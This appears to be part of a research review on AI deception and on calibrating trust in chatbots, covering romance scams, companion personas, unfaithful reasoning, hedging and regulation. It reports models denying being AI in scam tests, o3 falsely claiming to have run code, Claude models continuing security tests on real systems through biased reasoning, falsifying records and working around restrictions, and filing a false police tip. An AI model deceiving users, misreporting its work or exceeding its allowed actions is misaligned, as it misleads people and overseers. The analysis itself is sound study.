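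Zhan, Xu and colleagues quote a strict definition of deception in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*: a deceiver intentionally tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, to achieve some further goal. Only something with beliefs, goals and an idea of other minds can do that. Zhan and colleagues think that large language models cannot, partly because they lack the ability to reason and plan. That part of the argument is out of date, since current models plan and carry out tasks that last many hours. Whether they have beliefs is still in dispute.

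A looser definition of deception doesn't depend on what the deceiver believes or intends. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, describe an account by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, on which an AI system is deceptive when it leads users away from beliefs they would otherwise endorse. Deception without intent also occurs in nature, as when a weak sparrow with a strong bird's markings misleads its rivals. Taken literally, though, the looser definition would also count a misleading misprint as deception.

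One way to define deception is as a falsehood that someone comes to believe and that either benefits a person or is rewarded during the system's training. Peter Park and colleagues defined AI deception in roughly this way in a 2023 survey. A misprint doesn't qualify, because it benefits nobody. A swindler's lie does, and so does a chatbot's false claim to have checked its work, if raters have rewarded such claims. This definition lets us call the chatbot's claim deceptive without first deciding whether the chatbot intends anything.

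Deception doesn't need a false statement. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues repeat an example in which John asks his new girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before.

Deception involving AI systems can start with someone who uses the system to fool others, with the company that designed it, or with the system's own account of what it has done.

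### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online, wins their trust over weeks of text messages, and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal gangs run these scams from guarded compounds in South-East Asia, where many of the workers are themselves trafficking victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that accounts linked to such scams have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years.

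The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found and befriended targets, and senior staff took over to ask for money. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. The researchers heard of no scam that ran without people. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

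Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the befriending. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how relationships form online and that it involved texting two people for a week. One partner was a staff member with six hours of training. The other was a language model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructed to pass as human. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished it.

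At the end, participants trusted the model more than the human (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and for how connected they felt (p = 0.020). They also rated the model as more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

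With so few people, these percentages are very rough. If ten out of 22 comply, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. A gap of ten to four would be statistically significant on an exact test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The human also recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

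The human partners were also a weak benchmark. They were staff who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while a real scammer has months of practice and may face violence if he fails. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the model, but the staff may just have been less eager to chat. The study also required at least 15 minutes of chat a day with each partner, so it cannot show whether a model could get a stranger to reply.

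A study of 22 people is enough to show that a model can pass for a person for a week. Some participants had doubts, and one asked their partner whether he was using AI to answer. He replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," the participant wrote afterwards. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained signs that participants could recognize once they had a reason to look.

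In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same human persona and asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 conversations. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an accountant who keeps a promise to the boss to lie to the auditors, which is honest towards the boss but dishonest towards the auditors. A model that keeps up a human persona is in much the same position, because the scammer can rely on it to mislead the person it is talking to.

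The researchers also tested filters that screen conversations for harmful content. They had a model write 250 week-long conversations of the kind that come before the request for money, and ran them through tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The tools flagged up to 19% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason, so the researchers counted none as caught. One tool, for example, flagged an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. Meta's tool did flag 98% of conversations about fake tax demands, which contained threats.

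That failure is less serious than it sounds, because a scammer's messages look like a friend's until somebody mentions money, and a filter that flagged them would also flag real friends' messages. Gressel and colleagues suggest tracking the whole conversation instead, and looking for intimacy that grows quickly and is followed by talk of investment.

Weeks of daily attention used to be a sign that somebody cared, because it took so much labour. Scammers could fake it, but to save effort they dropped targets who seemed poor or sceptical. If models greatly reduce that labour, scammers will have less reason to leave those people alone.

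### Personas

A company can profit from a false impression without telling a lie. Simone Natale, a media scholar, calls this "banal deception". As Zhan and colleagues explain it, the system has no motive to deceive. The false belief comes from the setting in which people encounter the system, and designers can arrange that setting so that users' own mental shortcuts mislead them.

An AI system may deceive even someone who knows she is talking to a machine. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) argues that people can feel understood by a machine while knowing what it is. It cites a study of school students who called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

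A persona can stir feelings in a user who knows it is a machine, but it misleads her only when it makes her expect something specific that isn't true. She might think that her companion has been wondering about her since yesterday, that it will be hurt if she leaves, or that it will keep her secrets. She can believe these things while knowing it is software, because most people have only a vague idea of what such software does. These false expectations differ from Maynard's honest non-signals, such as fluency, which are features the chatbot really has.

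Bhat and Long looked for misleading features in six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. One of them gave each chatbot ten prompts in early 2025 and recorded what she saw, so the results depend on her interpretation. They objected that text appears gradually, as if the chatbot were thinking, when the whole answer is typically ready almost at once. This is partly mistaken, because a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Claude also wrote "I'm here for you" in reply to a message about loneliness, which is harder to defend if it leads the user to expect that someone will notice when they stop writing.

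Developers do not plan every humanlike feature of a chatbot. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?* that developers choose a chatbot's name, voice and chat window, but that other humanlike features come from its training text, in which people describe their own lives and feelings. A model may therefore mention feelings that nobody planned. Babel and colleagues count humanlike design as deceptive whether or not the designer intended it, which contradicts their own definition of deception as a deliberate act. If deception is instead defined as a profitable falsehood, an unplanned feature becomes deceptive when the company keeps it because it retains paying customers.

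Babel and colleagues do not want to ban such design, but they sort systems by the claims each makes about itself and ask for a better justification as those claims grow.

| What the system claims | Example | When it is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner | There is no deception to justify |
| A human manner, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant for looking up information | Should be the standard for most uses |
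| Aims of its own, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Only for a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
| Feelings and a lasting self | A companion that says "I love our chats" | Only if absolutely necessary, in life-or-death situations |

The argument for allowing some deception is that it may benefit the user. Babel and colleagues mention research that casts doubt on whether a robot can work well as a tutor or companion if it is open about its lack of agency. But the designer decides whether the benefit is large enough to justify the deception, and a company that earns more from attached users has a reason to overestimate it.

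Tarsney's account suggests a fairer test, which is whether the user would mind if she knew the truth. A runner who realises that her coaching app has no beliefs about her has probably lost very little, because she wanted encouragement and got it. Someone who has turned down invitations to avoid leaving a companion app alone would have good reason to mind.

The strictest row of the table also rests on a questionable premise. Babel and colleagues call a machine's claim to have a self an explicit lie because, they argue, machines cannot currently have emotions or intentions. Yet they say in a footnote that they are neutral about whether AI systems are sentient. If that question is open, a chatbot's claim to have feelings is unsupported but not known to be false. The lack of support is still a good enough reason for a company to avoid the claim.

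Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had encountered answers they considered deceptive. Oversimplified answers were reported by 118 users, outdated information by 104, factual errors by 87, misleading implications by 59 and invented stories by 36. Most of these are simply faults. An outdated answer, for example, normally benefits nobody. Half of the users held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users.

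Among survey respondents who noticed a deceptive answer from ChatGPT, 54% went on using it, 39% used it less and 7% said they stopped. The survey included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, so it missed anyone who had given up earlier. It also could not measure deception that users had failed to notice. This is a particular problem for personas, because users who still have a false impression do not know to report it.

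### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companies that make companion apps have an especially strong reason to encourage users to become attached, because the relationship is what they sell. Babel and colleagues cite reports that chatbots on Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, have used emotional blackmail to keep users talking and to sell them upgrades.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. When the researchers tested such replies on American adults, the most effective kept people chatting up to 14 times as much after their goodbye as a neutral reply did. People stayed out of curiosity or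 anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app.

This kind of manipulation does not always involve deception. Guilt can keep someone talking to a companion app even if he is sure that the app has no feelings to hurt. But a hint that the companion has something to tell him is deceptive, because the model makes something up only after he asks.

Lonely people may be the most vulnerable to this deception. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had been thinking about their loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human-like. They also describe users who felt close to their voice assistant and were reluctant to exchange it for an equally capable one. A company could exploit that reluctance by raising its prices.

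### Models' accounts of themselves

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask how it reached that answer. The chatbot will usually give a sensible explanation, but it produces the explanation the same way as the rest of its text, and the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. The model had apparently learned to explain addition as people do, even though it had learned to add differently.

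Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a direct record of how they reached the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In these cases, someone relying on the written reasoning would usually have been misled about why the model chose its answer.

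Models can also misreport what they have done. In April 2025 the non-profit laboratory Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it couldn't. When asked for details in one conversation, it named the model of laptop it had supposedly used. Training may encourage such claims, because a rater who can't see whether the code ran may prefer an answer that says it did.

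A more serious case in 2026 misled the models' developer. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left them connected. Anthropic said the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In a fuller assessment in September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

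The researchers reran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

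The researchers questioned the model afterwards but could not establish what it had believed. Its answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see them. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less confident than it claimed.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The same tendency appeared in a business simulation, where Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. People do this too, and we don't always call them liars. By the strict definition, Claude Mythos 5 deceived Anthropic only if it knew better, which the evidence does not establish. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues mention a 2021 warning by Owain Evans and colleagues that fits the case well. A system required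 only to say what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever it would benefit from saying, so it could sincerely give a false account of itself.

The models in these tests did not try to conceal what they had done, and another model acknowledged its biased reasoning when the researchers questioned it. Models have behaved worse in simulations designed to find such failures. Anthropic describes cases in which a model altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. These cases show that a model can falsify the record of its work, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

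An AI system's account of itself therefore needs checking, like its other outputs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for further incidents. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, so the search depended partly on one model's judgement of another. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents.

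The woman with the headache cannot do any of this. If the chatbot tells her that it has consulted a drug database, she should ask to see the entry. If she challenges it and it apologises for not having looked, the apology is also weak evidence, because models tend to agree with their users and may admit to mistakes they did not make.

### A false tip to the police

An AI system can also mislead people who never chose to use it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world effect.

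Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The police found out only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later. They then found the tip in the site's records, but it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

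A detective who believed the tip would have had a false belief about a murder case, but it is harder to identify a deceiver. Nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police, and the published facts do not suggest that the model was trying to. Its task was to do the kind of thing people do on a web page, and people use that page to offer information. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune mentions no restriction that stood in the way of the tip, so a simpler explanation may be that the model treated a real form as an exercise.

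The detective would have assumed that the form was filled in by a person with something to report. Telling Claude's users that Claude is a machine does not make that assumption any safer. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That prevents another such tip from those evaluations, but customers also use AI agents on the open web.

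### What could honest design fix?

Honest design would help most with misleading personas, because the company controls what its chatbot claims. It can train a companion chatbot not to claim to have feelings and to let users leave when they say goodbye. Some false impressions would remain, because people tend to attribute human qualities to objects, and a company can avoid encouraging this tendency but can't remove it. People name their robot vacuum cleaners, and participants in an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel saw intentions in simple moving shapes.

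Honest design would help against scammers only when they use an honest company's model. If Claude had admitted to being an AI whenever someone asked, at least one of the friendships in the week-long study would probably have ended early. But a gang can switch to a model that anyone can download and modify, or go back to using people. Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves have the same weakness, since a gang already committing fraud will not be deterred by a disclosure rule.

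Models' false accounts of themselves are the hardest to prevent through design, because good intentions are not enough. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be honest, and Claude still misled the company. But developers can give users, alongside the model's own account, a record made by ordinary software of which pages the model opened, what code it ran and which files it changed. Tarsney similarly proposes that companies disclose the model's version, its prompts and its unedited output. A record of o3's actions would have shown its users at once that it had run no code. But the woman could learn from such a record only that the chatbot opened a page about warfarin, not whether its answer depended on what the page said.

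## What helps people match their reliance to a system's accuracy?

The woman with the headache needs something that makes her less likely to act on a wrong answer about ibuprofen but no less likely to act on a right one. Anything that makes her less likely to act on either kind of answer only makes her more suspicious of the system.

Whether more suspicion helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a warning lowers people's acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by five. If half of the system's answers are wrong, the warning leads people to reject seven or eight more wrong answers and two or three more right ones out of every 100. If 95% of the answers are right, it leads them to reject almost five more right answers and, on average, less than one more wrong one. Researchers often make the system wrong half the time so that they can observe enough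 errors, which makes remedies that increase suspicion look better than they would in ordinary use. The added suspicion may still be worthwhile when a mistake is dangerous, as it is with warfarin.

### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot can begin a doubtful answer with "I'm not sure, but", which gives users a reason to check that answer and not the others. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such phrases in 2024, in an experiment that Yazan and colleagues later built on. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, which was right half the time. For two of the groups, half of these answers began with a hedge, either in the first person (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") for one group or impersonal (such as "It's unclear, but it seems") for the other.

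When the system's answer was wrong, people got the question right 48% of the time if the answer had an impersonal hedge and 33% of the time if it had no hedge. But the same hedge on a right answer lowered their accuracy from 95% to 83%. The first-person hedge had smaller effects, raising accuracy from 44% to 52% when the system was wrong and lowering it from 92% to 89% when the system was right. On the questions the system got wrong, people who never saw its answers were right 65% of the time, so neither hedge fully offset the effect of seeing a wrong answer.

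The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

Hedging would work much better if it were concentrated on wrong answers. Suppose a system that is right 95% of the time put the impersonal hedge on every answer. By these figures, its users would lose about 11 right answers in 100 and avoid less than one wrong one. If it hedged 80% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, they would lose about one right answer and avoid 0.6 wrong ones, which is a reasonable trade when mistakes are dangerous.

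In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than users could, so models have some of the information they would need to hedge in the right places. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an attempt to show users such probabilities directly. In the experiment, 400 people each answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and then answered again. One group saw the model's less probable words highlighted in pink or red. Another saw a reminder to verify the advice, and a third saw an argument for an answer without the answer itself. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

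| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more right advice, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance. One problem is that a word's probability reflects choices of phrasing as well as facts. For example, a model may give similar probabilities to "drug" and "medicine" in a correct sentence.

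The wording of a hedge can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase, but the gaps are far too wide to be chance.

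Labels beside an answer have had much weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots indicated high or low confidence, for example as "85%" or "30%". People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The indicators seemed to have less effect on the medical question, even though 79% of people in a separate survey considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health. Participants only rated a screenshot and made no decision based on it, so the effect might be larger in real use.

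Even an accurate confidence label can mislead someone who misunderstands it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some of whom took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A label of "85%" could lead a user like her to check less.

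### Explanations and sources

Users can check an AI system's response by looking for mistakes in its explanation or by comparing the answer with an independent source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system answered half of the questions correctly. Its responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. People also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7.

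| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The changes from row to row are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, and people judged the explanations of wrong answers to be just as good. Someone using a system that is nearly always right would still benefit from explanations, because most of the additional answers she accepted would be right, but the explanations would not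 help her find the wrong ones.

Showing sources helped people match their reliance to the system's accuracy. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. Chatbots normally explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus sources. In that comparison, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by about six points and left agreement with right ones roughly unchanged.

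This modest benefit came even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the system's answer was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't open any. They also spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

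All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is. Users may not find out, because they seldom follow a chatbot's links. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened came from links the chatbot supplied.

A user who checks a chatbot's answer by searching the web can end up with the same mistake. In that quiz, people who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but people who visited more non-AI websites were not. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm them. They also cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true.

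Explanations seem to help only when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Someone with no medical training would struggle to check an explanation of how the liver breaks down warfarin, but she could find and read a sentence quoted from the leaflet in her medicine box. Users interviewed by Warren and colleagues asked for such excerpts so that they wouldn't have to search a whole page.

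Contradictions within an explanation are also easy to check, though people often miss them. One wrong explanation in the experiment by Kim and colleagues put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. This difference may partly reflect the questions, because the researchers had not planned the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the 12 wrong explanations.

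Lumbroso (2026) concludes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an explanation should give its reader something to test. He cites research on older decision aids, which found that showing people how heavily a system had weighed each factor made them accept more advice without helping them judge it, whereas showing them similar examples improved their decisions.

### Thinking first

People who form their own view first can compare it with the system's answer. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these on 199 people, years before today's chatbots. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time helped them. In the ordinary designs, its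 suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the three forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the design.

When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing ones. Their accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% that people achieved without AI. But accuracy across all the questions was almost the same, 56% and 57%. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. The forcing designs thus seem to have reduced mistakes when the system was wrong but added mistakes when it was right. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same changes would make people less accurate overall.

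The steps mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. *AI Watchdog* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from thinking hard.

Tests with language models have been no more encouraging. Everyone in the law-school experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, yet people who saw the unmodified advice still switched to wrong answers 56% of the time. Leaving out the advice's final answer, which forced people to work through the argument, reduced this rate to 37%, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often. When the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first estimate,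 and some apparently decided working it out wasn't worth the effort.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested steps that people take after seeing the AI's output. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if its most important step failed, and some did both. None of these groups accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who just clicked "Proceed". The group that looked for assumptions had the highest accuracy in the raw results, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Such an unstable result gives little reason to recommend the step. Participants rated doing both steps as the most helpful, although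 it did not make them significantly more accurate.

### Warnings

Warnings take users almost no effort, but the reminder in the law-school experiment worked surprisingly well. It began "Remember to verify this information" and appeared with all the advice in that group, right or wrong. People who saw it followed wrong advice less often and right advice, if anything, more often. Of the three changes, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. Perhaps it made people read the argument more carefully without giving them extra work.

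The reminder may not work as well elsewhere. The result comes from two logic questions and about 100 people in each group, and the same reminder did not significantly improve the ratio in the bean-counting task. Liao and Sundar's warning icon did not lower trust in false health claims either. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also raises the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. Someone who has seen the reminder with many good answers will probably overlook it when an answer is bad.

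### AI literacy and plainer interfaces

Training might help people in a way that a repeated warning can't, by teaching them which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. Two experiments by Yazan and colleagues give mixed evidence, and neither trained anyone. In the quiz, people who said they were more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the flood-barrier experiment, where the task had no correct answer, people who rated their AI literacy more highly were more likely to follow the assistant's advice over the experts'. Familiarity also comes with use, and frequent users in the quiz reported more literacy and trusted chatbots more.

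ChatGPT's errors still misled doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI, but that trial had no untrained group for comparison. To test whether training helps, researchers would have to assign people to it at random and measure separately how often they accept right and wrong answers. Otherwise, a course that only made people more suspicious could look successful because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

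Making chatbots less human-like would make them somewhat less enjoyable to use, and it isn't clear that it would help people match their reliance to a system's accuracy. The quiz suggested that warmth makes people a little more inclined to agree with both right and wrong answers. If so, removing it might mostly lower agreement with both. But in the flood-barrier experiment, the plainest assistant was the most persuasive.

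### Accuracy records

When a system's accuracy is published for different kinds of question, users can focus their checking on the kinds it often gets wrong. Suppose that 90% of the questions a chatbot gets about medicines concern common drugs, on which it is right 99% of the time, and the rest concern rare drugs, on which it is right 60% of the time. A user who knows only its overall accuracy, about 95%, can't tell which answers to check. A user who knows both figures can check only the answers about rare drugs, which make up a tenth of all answers but contain about four-fifths of the errors.

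People are unlikely to learn from their own experience how much to rely on a system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites research suggesting that people struggle to generalise a model's successes and failures from one domain to another.

Indirect evidence suggests that people would use a system's record on their kind of question. Payment and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants tell right answers from wrong ones. In the screenshot experiment, learning that an answer was wrong lowered people's trust in the chatbot by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and learning that it was right raised their trust by 0.5. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the confidence and source labels no longer made a significant difference. However, reading a table of error rates is much less vivid than seeing a mistake. A direct test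 would show some users the record for their kind of question and others only an overall score, then compare which answers each group accepted.

A record of a system's accuracy is useful only if it covers the kind of task the user has. A score on medical exam questions may be a poor guide to how a chatbot handles a worried message that leaves out half the relevant facts, and the score goes out of date when the company changes the model. A record also can't show which answers within a category are wrong. If the woman learns that the chatbot is right about warfarin 97% of the time, she still can't tell whether tonight's answer is wrong, but she can decide whether a 3% risk of error justifies a phone call.

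### Why companies may not adopt what works

Users often prefer the versions that mislead them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were least likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with sources and no explanation, and most likely when it came with an explanation alone. Yet they rated the justifications much higher in the explanation-only format. In the law-school experiment, the unmodified advice got the best average ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and making people more confident, and the highlighted version did significantly worse on all three. When Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested a search engine in 2024, first-person hedges made people less willing to use it. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when its suggestions were wrong.

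A company that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer will therefore tend to drop the hedges and keep the fluent explanations. Preference training can push the model in the same direction, as it can with sycophancy. A company that resists may lose customers to its rivals unless the law requires them to do the same.

Some useful changes are popular, though. People gave the highest ratings to answers with both an explanation and sources, and made somewhat fewer mistakes with them than with explanations alone, so a company can add sources without annoying users. It may also have a commercial reason to avoid confident errors. In the screenshot experiment, trust fell further when the chatbot had indicated high confidence, and one person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed expected to be "very mad" about a confident mistake and would probably give up AI. A hospital that buys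 an AI system can compare its doctors' decisions with and without hedges, and pay for the version that leads to fewer errors. Individual users can seldom make this comparison, because they often never learn which answers were wrong.

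## Can law make trust in AI systems warranted?

Law can require companies to do things they have little commercial reason to do. Standards, inspections and liability can make AI systems more trustworthy, and disclosure rules can make users better informed. Either kind of law could change how much the woman with the headache trusts her chatbot, but her trust becomes better warranted only if she gains good evidence that the chatbot is competent and serves her interests, or gets better at judging which answers to accept.

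### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The expert group whose idea of "trustworthy AI" Metzinger called nonsense listed seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines. People should be able to oversee AI systems, and the systems should be robust and safe, protect personal data, be open about how they work, treat people fairly, and take account of society and the environment. Somebody should also be accountable for what the systems do. Robustness, which includes accuracy, bears most directly on whether an answer about ibuprofen is right. The guidelines were voluntary, but they influenced the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, imposes duties such as testing and human oversight on "high-risk" systems (for example, those that screen job applicants), and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI.

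*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Suppose a medical chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 10,000. A regulator might accept that risk because the other 9,999 answers help people who would otherwise have had no advice. But the judgement depends on whose benefits and harms the regulator counts. The risk could be much higher for people on warfarin, and perhaps nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

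The Act also leaves much of the judgement to developers. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that Laux and colleagues criticised the draft law for relying on developers to assess risk, and wanted the public to take part. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, by Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, reports that Laux and colleagues also think the EU wants people to trust AI so that they will use it more and the economy will benefit. A law with that purpose could succeed by raising trust without making AI more trustworthy. In a working-paper version of their paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's trust might not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

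Despite this criticism, an acceptable-risk standard for AI could give users good evidence for trust, as the standards for medicines and bridges do. Those also carry a risk the authorities have judged acceptable, and much of people's trust in them is warranted because the limits are strict, someone other than the manufacturer checks them, and a patient can read the known side effects in a leaflet. A bare statement that an AI system complies would not be enough, because the woman could not learn from it how often the system is wrong about warfarin.

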